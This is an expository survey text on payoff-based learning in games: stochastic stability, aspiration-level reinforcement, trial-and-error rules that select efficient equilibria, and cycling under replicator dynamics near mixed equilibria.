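The table compares the criteria in four games. The first three have a = 4, d = 3 and c′ = 2. The fourth has a = 5, b = 1, c′ = 3 and d = 4, and is a stag hunt, a game in which the better equilibrium is the riskier one.

| Game | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant | Tree totals for (A,A) and (B,B) | Constant c for leaving (A,A) and (B,B) | Selected |
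|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 (original) | A | A | 1.00 and 1.08 | 0.49 and 0.33 | A |
| b = 1.5 | A | A | 1.17 and 1.08 | 0.49 and 0.66 | B |
| b = 1 (variant) | A | neither | 1.50 and 1.08 | 0.49 and 1.28 | B |
| Stag hunt | A | B | 1.40 and 0.78 | 0.26 and 1.41 | B |

At b = 1.5, the players end up at (B,B) even though (A,A) is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. According to the tree totals, the players end up at (A,A) only if b is above 12/7, or about 1.71. The constants c give nearly the same threshold.

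Chasparis proved that (B,B) is selected whenever it is strictly risk-dominant, and that (A,A) is selected whenever it is weakly risk-dominant and b is at least c′. He concluded that an equilibrium must be risk-dominant to be stochastically stable. This is true of the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but the games with b = 1.5 and b = 1 meet neither set of conditions, and in both of them (B,B) is selected without being risk-dominant.

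As with lock-in, adding a constant to every payoff, for example to make them all positive, can change which equilibrium the players learn. If we add 10 to every payoff in the game with b = 1.5, (A,A) then has the smaller tree total, and the players end up at (A,A). The larger the constant, the closer the tree condition comes to risk dominance, because the differences between the reciprocals of large, nearly equal numbers are almost proportional to the differences between the numbers.

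Simulations of the stag hunt agree with the prediction that the worse equilibrium is stochastically stable, but they don't test it cleanly. In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, Chasparis (2018) ran the plain rule with ε = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, and the players settled at (B,B), the worse equilibrium. With steps this small, play closely follows the mean dynamics, which lead from 50/50 to (B,B). A run that starts at 50/50 would therefore reach (B,B) whichever equilibrium was stochastically stable.

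The 2025 paper used much larger steps, with ε = 0.06 and λ = 0.04, and ran ten simulations for each of several run lengths. Under the plain rule, the players rarely played (A,A), whether or not their payoffs were noisy. This result is better evidence because the steps are large enough for a pair to leave (A,A) within a realistic number of rounds. In both papers, a modified rule that compares payoffs with an aspiration level led the players to (A,A).

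### Coordination games with many players

Chasparis used the trees to prove a theorem for games with any number of players and actions. He calls a game with positive payoffs a coordination game if a player who switches to a best response never makes anyone else worse off. In such games, even those without a potential function, the long-run probability concentrates entirely on pure Nash equilibria as λ and then ε go to zero.

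The proof starts at a profile that is not an equilibrium. Among the players who could switch to a best response, the one who would earn the most after switching moves, since that move has the least resistance. No one loses from such a move, so a sequence of them cannot return to its starting point and must end at an equilibrium. A tree whose root is not an equilibrium needs at least as many arrows as one rooted at an equilibrium, and some of them must have higher resistance, so its total resistance is higher.

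This argument relies on the resistance formula, but if all the pure equilibria are strict, its conclusion doesn't depend on the formula's weak point. In that case, every move away from an equilibrium is exponentially unlikely, while improving moves are not.

To illustrate the theorem, Chasparis simulated the link-formation game described earlier, again with a cost of 1/2 per link, but with six nodes in a circle. Each node can link only to its two immediate neighbours, and ε = λ = 0.005. Chasparis tracked the network's shape by recording the inverse of the total distance from each node to its neighbours. This equals 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.167, only if the links form a ring running in one direction.

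The nodes settled on such a ring. Each node receives information from the other five and pays for one link, so it earns 4.5. No node can earn more, so the outcome was better than the theorem guarantees. The game's other equilibria are lines, in which information flows both ways between every pair of neighbours except one, which has no link. The two end nodes of a line earn 4.5, and the four in the middle earn 4.

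Play should settle on the ring because lines are much easier to leave than rings. A node at the end of a line can replace its only link with one to the node at the other end and still earn 4.5. Information can then travel all the way round, so the middle nodes can each drop a link and gain 1/2. Since the first switch doesn't change the node's payoff, the new link replaces the old one with a probability equal to the weight it gets from the tremble, which is ε × 4.5, or about 2 per cent. In a ring, a node's best alternative is to add a second link, which earns it only 4.

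The simulation does not quite meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires every payoff to be positive, but a node that forms no links earns 0. The analysis also assumes that trembles are rare enough for the nodes to lock in between them, but with six nodes and λ = 0.005, some node trembles about every 33 rounds.

### How long the moves take

The results above describe the limit of an endless run, but for a finite run we also need to know how often the players move between equilibria. In the example game, one of the players trembles onto the other action about once every 1/λ rounds. The table gives rough estimates of how many of these trembles it takes to leave each equilibrium when λ is very small. The estimates allow for interrupted runs.

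| ε | Trembles to leave (B,B) | Trembles to leave (A,A) | Share of time at (A,A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 80 | about 75% |
| 0.05 | 800 | 11,000 | about 95% |
| 0.02 | 2 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^10 | above 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^21 | above 99.9999% |

Experimentation clearly selects (A,A) only when ε is so small that moves between the equilibria are extremely rare. At ε = 0.1, the pair moves fairly often, but it spends more than a fifth of its time at (B,B) and about 2 per cent at the mismatches. At ε = 0.01, it would spend almost all its time at (A,A), but a pair that starts at (B,B) would practically never get there through trembles. Halving ε roughly squares the number of trembles needed, while halving λ only doubles the number of rounds between them.

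With λ = 10^(−6) and one round per second, a pair of players with ε = 0.05 would need about 800 million rounds, or 25 years, to leave (B,B) for a mismatch. From there, the pair reaches (A,A) a little more than half the time and otherwise returns to (B,B).

If trembles are more frequent, the players can move directly from (B,B) to (A,A). While player 1 is still occasionally playing A after a tremble, player 2 may tremble onto A as well. When both play A, each gets a payoff of 4, so their probabilities of playing A can rise together. This requires a second tremble within roughly 1/ε rounds of the first, but much less luck afterwards. Applying the large-deviation calculation to both players at once gives a constant of about 0.08 instead of 0.33.

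The shortcut becomes the more likely route once λ exceeds roughly ε · e^(−0.25/ε), which is about 3 in 10,000 at ε = 0.05 but only about 1 in 10^13 at ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, a pair would leave (B,B) by the shortcut after roughly 100 million rounds, compared with more than 10^17 rounds through a mismatch.

The order of the limits is therefore a severe restriction in practice. The chain of single trembles describes the learners only if λ is exponentially small compared with ε, which is also when the waits are longest. All the simulations above used λ close to ε or far above it. In that range, players can move by routes that the trees omit, so the tree totals do not determine which equilibrium the players will favour.

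A finite run that stays at one equilibrium is also weak evidence that this equilibrium is stochastically stable. With ε = 0.02 and rare trembles, a pair that starts near (B,B) would still be there after millions of trembles, even though it spends less than 0.1 per cent of its time there in the long run. Over such a period, the starting strategies and the first few dozen rounds explain the outcome better than the trees do.

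Chasparis notes that small steps may make the waits too long for engineering systems, and suggests using large steps at first and smaller ones later. In the example game, a pair could begin at ε = 0.1, where it moves between equilibria after a few dozen trembles, and then reduce ε to make its behaviour steadier. If it reduces ε quickly, it has about a 75 per cent chance of being at (A,A) when the moves stop. To raise that chance, it would have to spend a long time at intermediate values such as 0.05, where it is at (A,A) more of the time but each move from (B,B) takes hundreds of trembles.

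## Reinforcement measured against an aspiration level

Under the rules considered so far, every positive payoff strengthens the action that earned it, so a player who gets 2 at a mismatch becomes more likely to repeat the action that led there. A player can avoid this by comparing each payoff with an aspiration level, the payoff it treats as the threshold for success. Payoffs above this level strengthen the action just played, and payoffs below it weaken that action. Such a player leaves a bad profile because its payoff there is below the aspiration level, without having to tremble. But it may also stay at a profile that is not an equilibrium if its payoff there is above that level.

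### The Bush–Mosteller rule

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, analyse a version of Bush and Mosteller's model that Macy and Flache had simulated in 2002. Let ρ be the aspiration level. After each round, the player converts its payoff u into a stimulus

s = (u − ρ)/D,

where D is the distance from ρ to whichever of the player's possible payoffs lies furthest from it. The stimulus is therefore between −1 and 1. If p was the probability of the action just played, it becomes

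- p + εs(1 − p) after a success (s ≥ 0), and
- p + εsp after a failure (s < 0).

A success moves the action's probability part of the way to 1, as before, while a failure moves it part of the way to 0. The player must know D but needs no information about the other players.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. A player always earns 1 more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With ρ = 2, payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 give stimuli of 1, 1/2, −1/2 and −1. The table shows one round for two players who start at 50/50 with ε = 0.5.

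| Outcome | Payoffs | Player 1's new probability of cooperating | Player 2's new probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 4, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mutual defection makes cooperation more likely because a payoff of 1 disappoints both players. A lone defection makes both less cooperative, since it rewards the defector and punishes the cooperator. With these numbers, two players who start with the same probability p of cooperating always keep a common p. It closes a fraction ε/2 of its gap to 1 when their actions match, and falls by a fraction ε when they differ. The average change per round is

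ε(1 − p)(1/2 − p − p²).

This is zero at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. p tends to rise below that value and fall above it. At the rest point, the players' actions differ in 46 per cent of rounds, and each player earns 1.73 on average. That is more than the equilibrium payoff of 1, but less than the 3 from cooperation or either player's aspiration.

### Reaching cooperation by chance

The average change is also zero at p = 1, where both players always cooperate. They can get there through a lucky run of matching actions. Macy and Flache called this stochastic collusion. The players reach self-sustaining cooperation by chance, without agreeing to cooperate or foreseeing the benefit.

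With ε = 0.5, seven matches in a row take the pair from p = 0.37 to above 0.9, which has about a 1 in 28 chance of happening. From there, the chance that they cooperate in every later round is about even. With ε = 1/16, the pair needs 59 matches in a row to get above 0.9, which has roughly a 1 in 10^12 chance. Pairs can also get there through interrupted runs, so the real waits are shorter than these figures suggest, but simulations show the same contrast. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs from 50/50 at each step size. With ε = 0.5, nearly all the pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With ε = 1/16, p was still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds.

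Small steps made learners with the basic rule less likely to get stuck on a bad profile, but here small steps keep the players away from an outcome that both prefer to the equilibrium.

The mean dynamics are misleading near full cooperation. At p = 0.99, both players cooperate in 98 per cent of rounds, and each time p rises by 0.005ε. In the other 2 per cent, at least one player defects (almost always just one), and p falls by 0.99ε. The falls are so much larger that p falls on average, even though it rises in almost every round. A pair that happens to avoid the falls for long enough will probably avoid them forever, for the same reason that basic learners with constant steps can lock in.

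This also explains a puzzle that led Izquierdo and colleagues to study the model. Macy and Flache had reported that up to 100 per cent of their simulated pairs locked in on cooperation, but under the rule p can never reach 1 from a lower value. As with the basic rule, the players' actions can stop changing while their strategies only approach certainty. If p rises to exactly 1 in a simulation, the computer must have rounded it.

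### Self-reinforcing and self-correcting equilibria

Macy and Flache distinguished two kinds of outcome that attract such learners, and Izquierdo and co-authors defined them precisely in 2007. A self-reinforcing equilibrium is a pure profile at which every player's payoff exceeds its aspiration level. A self-correcting equilibrium is an asymptotically stable rest point of the mean dynamics, so solutions that start near it stay near and converge to it. In the example above, mutual cooperation is self-reinforcing and the point at 0.37 is self-correcting, but neither is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

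Flache and Macy originally required only that a self-correcting equilibrium have zero expected change and some chance of both reward and punishment. Izquierdo and colleagues use a stag hunt to show that this definition is too weak. Each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0, and the aspiration level is 0.5. When each player cooperates with probability 0.5, the expected change is zero, but small deviations lead the players away, so this point meets the definition without being self-correcting.

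Which attractor matters depends on how long one watches. Izquierdo and colleagues borrow names for the time scales from Binmore and Samuelson:

- In the medium run, when the number of rounds times ε is moderate, players with small steps follow the mean dynamics.
- In the long run, they linger near a self-correcting equilibrium, if the mean dynamics lead to one.
- In the ultralong run, they settle on a self-reinforcing equilibrium, if the game has one.

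With large steps, the players reach the last stage so quickly that the earlier ones are hard to see. With small steps, the last stage may be too far off to matter in practice.

Trembles prevent permanent cooperation. In the simulations, each player picked the wrong action with probability 0.001, which with two actions means a tremble rate λ of 0.002. A cooperating pair therefore has a mistaken defection about once every 500 rounds. With ε = 0.5, the mistake lowers both players' cooperation probability to about 0.5, but they usually recover soon. With ε = 0.25, it lowers the probability only to 0.75, but recovery usually takes much longer. If the players drift back to the rest point, they need 14 matches in a row to get above 0.9, compared with the seven needed with ε = 0.5. Small trembles shift the self-correcting equilibrium only slightly because it does not depend on an unbroken run.

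Trembles can also determine which of two self-reinforcing equilibria players reach. If the aspiration level in the prisoner's dilemma is lowered to 0.5, mutual defection satisfies the players too. Without trembles, about 70 per cent of 10,000 simulated pairs settled on cooperation when ε = 0.5 and the players started with a 90 per cent probability of cooperating. With trembles, the simulations suggest that mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome. One mistaken defection is enough to upset cooperation, because the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. At mutual defection, a player who cooperates by mistake earns 0 and becomes less likely to do so again, while the other earns 4 for defecting. The players would leave mutual defection only if both cooperated by mistake at the same time.

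### Where to set the aspiration level

In a game with two players, two actions each and at least one self-reinforcing equilibrium, players who do not tremble converge to such an equilibrium with probability one if two conditions hold. No payoff can exactly equal an aspiration level, and the players' aspirations must be either both above or both below the payoffs they can guarantee themselves with a pure strategy. In the example game, where matches give 4 or 3 and mismatches give 2, this result implies quite different outcomes for different aspiration levels.

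| Aspiration level of both players | Profiles that satisfy both | Where play ends without trembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | all four | any of the four |
| 2.5 | (A,A) and (B,B) | either equilibrium |
| 3.5 | (A,A) | (A,A) |
| 4.5 | none | it never settles |

The pair may take extremely long to benefit from an aspiration level of 3.5, although it looks ideal. With small steps, the mean dynamics lead away even from (A,A), because when one player lapses, the other becomes dissatisfied with A. The dynamics have a stable rest point where each player chooses A with probability 0.64 and earns about 2.95, less than at either equilibrium. Whoever chooses 3.5 must also know that the pair can earn 4 rather than only 3.

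Players who lack that knowledge can adjust their aspirations to experience. Izquierdo and colleagues cite work by Karandikar and others (1998) on players with evolving aspirations and a bias towards repeating their last action (inertia). In such models, mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome of social dilemmas, and in some settings the only one.

### What uncoupled players can reach

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may be welcome, but an engineer who wants players to reach a Nash equilibrium in any game needs a different result. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled process always finds an equilibrium if the equilibrium must be a properly stable rest point of the process. Their theorem also covers the mean dynamics of reinforcement with a fixed aspiration level.

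One of their proofs uses a game by Jordan. Three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. The only equilibrium is for every player to choose each action with probability 1/2.

If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability moves from 1/2 to some nearby value y, because it has to keep player 3 indifferent. The other two players' probabilities stay at 1/2. Dynamics that always converge to the equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed and it does not know player 3's, so it must also be at rest at y in the original game whenever the others are at 1/2. This holds for every y near 1/2, so player 1 does not correct a small deviation in its own strategy while the others stay at 1/2. The same is true of the other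 two players. The diagonal of the linearised system is therefore zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have the negative real parts that stability requires.

The argument does not depend on players trying to raise their payoffs. The obstacle is what they don't know about each other, and as long as their behavior changes smoothly and deterministically, they cannot overcome it by making better use of the same information.

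Random search avoids this obstacle but needs some memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) prove that players who see everyone's actions but remember only the last round still cannot be sure of reaching a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The following game shows why.

| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y | Player 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
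| Player 1 plays Z | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (Z,Z). At every profile, at least one player is giving a best reply. That player must keep its current action, because it doesn't know the other's payoffs, and they could make the current profile the only equilibrium, which a reliable rule must not leave. So only one player can move at a time. Getting from (X,X) to (Z,Z) directly would require both players to switch at once. If only one player is at Z, the other is earning 1 and doesn't switch, so the players never reach (Z,Z).

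Their rule with two rounds of memory avoids this trap. A satisfied player can change actions until a profile has repeated, so play can reach (Z,Z).

Allowing mixed strategies is another way around this problem. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan, Pavel and Yüksel (2024) study satisficing paths, which are sequences of strategies in which any player who is best-responding keeps its strategy while the others may change theirs in any way. They prove that in every finite game, some satisficing path leads from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium.

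In the game above, such a path takes two steps from (X,X). At (X,X), player 1 is satisfied and player 2 is not. Player 2 then plays X with probability 0.4 and Y with probability 0.6, instead of switching to its best reply, Y. Player 1 now earns 0.4 from X and could earn 0.6 from Y, so it is dissatisfied. Player 2 is still dissatisfied, so both may move, and they can go straight to (Z,Z).

The general proof works roughly the same way. Dissatisfied players first make as many others dissatisfied as they can, even if this lowers their own payoffs. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, they can all jump to an equilibrium together. If some players stay satisfied whatever the others do, the others can move to an equilibrium of the smaller game among themselves. The theorem shows that a route to equilibrium always exists, even though satisfied players must stay put. It does not establish how long random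 exploration would take to find one. Players also need a way to tell whether they are best-responding.

### Trial and error with four moods

Payoff-based players can notice when their payoff changes, even though they can't check whether they are playing a best reply. Slides on strategic learning from Brookings (2016) begin with simple experimentation, a rule in which each player keeps a benchmark action and the payoff it brought, occasionally tries another action, and adopts it if its payoff is higher. In weakly acyclic games, where some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads from any profile to a pure equilibrium, players who follow this rule and experiment at a small enough rate play an equilibrium nearly all the time.

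In other games, a player's benchmark may become outdated because another player has changed its action, and the player then needs to search again. Young's trial-and-error rule (2009) adds moods for this purpose. A content player tries another action with a small probability λ. If that action pays more than the benchmark, the player adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmark. Otherwise, it keeps its old benchmark. In all other rounds, players who are not discontent play their benchmark action, and their mood changes as follows.

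| Current mood | Payoff above benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff below benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | hopeful | content | watchful |
| Hopeful | content, with the new payoff as benchmark | content | watchful |
| Watchful | hopeful | content | discontent |

A discontent player picks an action at random every round. After each try, it may accept the action and its payoff as the new benchmark and become content. It is more likely to do so if the payoff is high, and less likely if its old benchmark was high.

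Suppose both players in the example game are content at (B,B), with a benchmark of 3. Player 1 tries A and gets 2, so B remains its default action. Player 2 also gets 2 and becomes watchful. If player 1 returns to B in the next round, player 2 gets 3 and is content again. The watchful mood keeps a single experiment from setting off a search. But if player 1 tries A twice in a row, player 2 becomes discontent and starts acting at random. This soon makes player 1 discontent too, and the players may then settle on any pair of actions.

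A single experiment is enough to change play at a mismatch. If player 1 is at A, player 2 is at B, and player 1 tries B, then player 1 gets 3 instead of 2 and adopts B. Player 2 becomes hopeful, gets 3 again in the next round, and raises its benchmark. With λ = 0.01, a content pair leaves a mismatch after about 50 rounds on average. Leaving either equilibrium requires two experiments at the right moments, so it takes thousands of rounds.

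Young's theorem rests on the same comparison. By this theorem, in any game with generic payoffs and at least one pure equilibrium, the share of time the players spend at pure equilibria can be brought as close to 100% as desired by making λ small enough. "Generic" rules out special coincidences among the payoffs, including those in games that split into groups of players who do not affect each other.

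Trial-and-error learners also avoid the very long waits of reinforcement learners with small steps. If both try A in the same round at (B,B), each gets 4 and adopts A immediately. With λ = 0.01, this happens once in 10,000 rounds on average. However, the pair can also leave (A,A) after one player experiments twice in a row, so the chance of leaving is of order λ² at both equilibria. Play therefore spends a positive share of time at each equilibrium as λ goes to zero, and the rule does not select the better one.

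### Selecting efficient outcomes

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, changed how readily players accept a payoff. A discontent player accepts a payoff u with probability λ^F(u), where F is small, positive and falls as u rises. Suppose F(4) = 0.05 and F(3) = 0.1. Two discontent players who land on (A,A), which pays each of them 4, both accept it with probability λ^0.1. Two who land on (B,B), which pays each of them 3, both accept it with probability λ^0.2. When λ = 0.01, these probabilities are 63 and 40 per cent.

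The exponents add up across players, so only the total payoff matters. As λ goes to zero, the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit, and the players spend nearly all their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. With these exponents, though, the ratio grows slowly, reaching 10 to 1 only when λ is about 10^(−10).

*Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* notes that best-response dynamics, fictitious play and no-regret algorithms converge to some equilibrium in potential games, but that only log-linear learning is known to reach an efficient one. Pradelski and Young's rule is a payoff-based variant of log-linear learning, and its guarantee extends beyond potential games.

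Pradelski and Young find that when a game has no pure equilibrium, players in the long run tend to spend their time at profiles where the sum of all payoffs is high and the most that any player could gain by deviating alone is low. They may therefore favour a profile with a high total payoff even though someone could gain by leaving it.

In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2014) do not aim for equilibrium. Their players are either content or discontent, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. When a content player's action or payoff differs from its benchmark, for better or worse, the player stays content and adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmark with probability λ^(1−u), where u is the new payoff. Otherwise it becomes discontent. Discontent players try actions at random and accept each result with probability λ^(1−u) too. Content players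 experiment with an even lower probability. In the long run, the players spend nearly all their time at a profile with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Pradelski and Young's rule leads players to mutual defection, the only pure equilibrium, with a total payoff of 2, while Marden, Young and Pao's rule leads them to cooperate, for a total of 6. Under the second rule, if we divide the payoffs by 5 and set λ = 0.01, two discontent players both accept mutual cooperation with probability 2.5 per cent and mutual defection with probability 0.06 per cent.

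A player can still gain by defecting from cooperation, but under the second rule the gain doesn't last. The victim's payoff drops to 0, so the victim almost certainly becomes discontent and starts acting at random, which changes the defector's payoff. Every profile is about equally easy to upset under this rule, and the profiles differ in how readily players accept them. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, by contrast, a successful defector can adopt the new action while the victim is still only watchful, so cooperation is much easier to upset than an equilibrium.

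The theorem of Marden, Young and Pao requires that, at every profile, the members of any group of players be able to change some outsider's payoff. In Shah and Marden's two indistinguishable games, player 2 cannot affect player 1's payoff, which shows why a condition like this is needed.

### An aspiration level inside a reinforcement rule

All these rules compare a single payoff with a benchmark, so they work poorly when measurements are noisy. If a turbine's power reading fluctuates, it almost never equals the benchmark exactly, so a content player becomes hopeful or watchful nearly every round. According to Chasparis's 2017 paper on positive-payoff games, aspiration-based rules have strong convergence guarantees for many players and general games, but most assume exact payoffs, while reinforcement rules average out noise but have weaker guarantees.

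One remedy is for all players to hold their actions fixed during long exploration phases and compare average payoffs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing an average payoff of 3.1 from one of 3 with reasonable confidence takes about 800 rounds of each. The players must also synchronize their phases, and they respond slowly if the environment changes.

Chasparis combines the two approaches in a rule called aspiration-based perturbed learning automata. Each player trembles at rate λ and keeps a running average ρ of its payoffs as its aspiration level:

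ρ(t + 1) = ρ(t) + ν(u − ρ(t)),

where ν is a small constant. The strategy follows the basic reinforcement formula, but with the step multiplied by a factor φ. If the payoff is at least ρ, φ is 1. If it falls short, φ drops in proportion to the shortfall until it reaches a small positive number h. With h = 0.01, any shortfall of 0.01 or more reduces the step to a hundredth of its usual size. Unlike a Bush–Mosteller player, this player never weakens an action for disappointing it. It just reinforces it very little.

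At (B,B) with ε = 0.1, a player who trembles onto A alone gets 2 instead of its usual 3, so its probability of playing A rises only to 0.002, compared with 0.2 under the basic rule. If both players tremble onto A together, each gets 4, and the probability rises to 0.4, as it does under the basic rule. The rule therefore reinforces moves that lower payoffs much less, but reinforces moves that raise them as strongly as before. Leaving (A,A) always lowers payoffs at first, so the rule makes players less likely to leave this better equilibrium.

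Chasparis states that in coordination games, as λ and h go to zero, only payoff-dominant equilibria are stochastically stable. The proof is incomplete. It shows that players keep returning to the neighbourhood of some pure equilibrium, but this does not imply, as Chasparis infers, that the share of time they spend elsewhere vanishes. Chasparis also only sketches the last step, from equilibria in general to payoff-dominant ones. The result is of little use for games in which players disagree about which equilibrium is best.

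His 2018 simulation of the stag hunt, with ν = 0.001 and h = 0.01, does not settle the matter either. The players ended at (A,A) instead of (B,B), but with steps that small they follow the average motion, and the aspiration level changes where it leads. (Matches in that game pay 5 on A and 4 on B, and a mismatch pays 1 to the player on A and 3 to the player on B.)

When both players choose A and B with equal probability, the average payoff is 3.25. Once the aspiration level is near that value, payoffs of 5 and 4 count in full, and payoffs of 3 and 1 count for almost nothing. A is then reinforced more strongly than B if the other player chooses A with a probability above 4/9. Under the plain rule, that threshold is 3/5. A pair that starts at 50/50 is between the two thresholds, so it would go to (A,A) under the aspiration rule and to (B,B) under the plain rule. This difference would arise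 even if pairs never moved between equilibria afterwards.

Noise weakens the rule's protection but doesn't eliminate it. At (A,A) in the example game, if measurements scatter evenly around 4, about half of them fall below the running average and barely reinforce A, so the players learn more slowly. A tremble onto B still yields about 2, which is well below the average as long as the noise is much smaller than the gap between 4 and 2. If two equilibria yielded 4 and 3.9, ordinary fluctuations would hide most of the advantage. A larger h makes the player less sensitive to small shortfalls, but also makes it easier for inferior actions to be reinforced. In his two 2025 papers, Chasparis extended the analysis to noisy payoffs, and from coordination games to weakly acyclic games.

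## Mixed equilibria, cycles and entropy-based exploration

Most of the rules described so far lead players to a pure profile, so they can't reach equilibrium in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. The standard example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they don't. In the version used here, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. At every pure profile the loser would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 1/2.

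Let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose heads. Heads earns player 1 2y − 1 more than tails, and it earns player 2 1 − 2x more, so the mean dynamics are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Suppose both players favour heads. Player 2 then moves towards tails. Once player 2 mostly plays tails, player 1 follows, which makes heads attractive to player 2 again, and the cycle repeats. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant because the rate of change of its logarithm is (1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x) = 0. Each solution therefore stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium, neither converging to it nor spiralling away. A small loop takes 4π, or about 12.6, units of time.

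### Why volume stays constant

The circling is easier to understand if we replace each probability with its log-ratio, z = ln(x/(1 − x)). This is zero at 50/50, positive if the player prefers heads, and infinite at a pure strategy. In these coordinates the replicator equation becomes

dz₁/dt = 2y − 1 and dz₂/dt = 1 − 2x,

so a player's preference simply grows at the rate of the current payoff difference.

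A small rectangle of starting points in the plane of z₁ and z₂ keeps its area as the points move. The speed of z₁ depends on player 2's strategy but not on z₁ itself, since player 1's expected payoffs from heads and tails don't depend on how often player 1 plays them. Points with the same z₂ therefore move sideways together, which slants the rectangle but doesn't change its area. The same holds for the vertical motion. With more players and actions, volume is also preserved, because its growth rate is the sum of each coordinate's effect on its own speed, and every term in that sum is zero.

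If a mixed equilibrium attracted every solution that started nearby, a region around it would have to shrink to a point, which is impossible if its volume is constant. This argument doesn't apply to pure equilibria, because their log-ratios are infinite. Near (A,A) in the example game, both log-ratios grow by about 2 per unit of time, so a region of starting points moves towards infinity without changing area, while the corresponding probabilities all converge to (A,A).

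*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) credits Akin with discovering this property of the replicator equation and extends it to a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. A player using such a rule keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, then plays the strategy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty for being too certain. These rules are "no-regret", meaning that in the long run the player does as well on average as it would have done with the best single action. An entropy penalty gives the replicator equation, and a quadratic penalty gives a rule whose probabilities can reach zero in finite time. The rules preserve volume in the space of running totals for every game and every such penalty, so no fully mixed equilibrium can be asymptotically stable.

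A partly mixed equilibrium, in which some actions have probability zero, needs a further step because it lies on the boundary, where even a small neighbourhood has infinite volume. Under an entropy penalty, an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so we can delete the unused actions and study the smaller game that remains. The equilibrium is fully mixed in that game, so it isn't stable there and therefore can't be stable in the full game. Under a quadratic penalty, Flokas and colleagues show that players close to a stable partly mixed equilibrium would drop the unused actions within a finite time, after which the same argument applies. Only strict equilibria can therefore be asymptotically stable. Earlier work had already shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so in games without coincidental ties, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it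 is strict.

Although play keeps circling, its time average converges to equilibrium. After a full loop, z₁ returns to its starting value, so 2y − 1 averages zero over the loop and y averages 1/2. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that time averages also converge to equilibrium in other two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, for a broad class of penalties.

In games that are not zero-sum, the averages may not settle. Shapley gave a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium. In one version, player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2, and player 2 earns 1 for choosing the next action after player 1's in a fixed circular order. All other payoffs are 0. Under fictitious play, players spiral away from the equilibrium and converge to a cycle with six stages. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) notes that the replicator equation and several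 other dynamics share this behaviour. Shapley's cycle attracts nearby play, unlike the loops in Matching Pennies, where a small displacement moves play onto a different loop. Flokas and colleagues also proved that any set that attracts nearby play under the replicator equation must contain at least one pure profile, so a stable cycle cannot lie wholly in the interior.

### Circling with random steps

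Actual learners take random steps, which could in principle push them into the equilibrium or out to the edge. *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm* (Posch, 1994) settled much of this question for Arthur's rule with C = 1 in two-player games with two actions per player and positive payoffs. Under this rule, steps shrink like 1/n in round n.

The proof tracks the quantity that the differential equation conserves, which in Matching Pennies is x(1 − x)y(1 − y). In the random process this quantity varies, but its average change in round n is at most of order 1/n². These changes have a finite sum, so the quantity converges with probability one. Its limit can fall in any interval between 0 and the value at the equilibrium, so with positive probability the players approach one of the closed curves and follow it around the equilibrium forever. Otherwise they converge to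 the equilibrium or to the boundary. Cycling is also the main result of the published version, *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (Posch, 1997).

For some payoffs, play can converge to the boundary. If the winner got 3 and the loser 2, both payoffs would exceed C, and the players could end up playing the same pure profile forever, even though one of them would always lose. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the loser's probability of switching shrinks too slowly for this to happen.

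The cycles also become extremely long. Time in the mean dynamics grows like the logarithm of the round number, so a loop that takes 12.6 units of time multiplies the round number by about 290,000. A pair that starts a loop in round 1,000 completes it around round 290 million, and most of those rounds fall in the last part of the loop. As Posch points out, one therefore can't expect a player's average strategy over all rounds to converge, even though the time average in the differential equation does.

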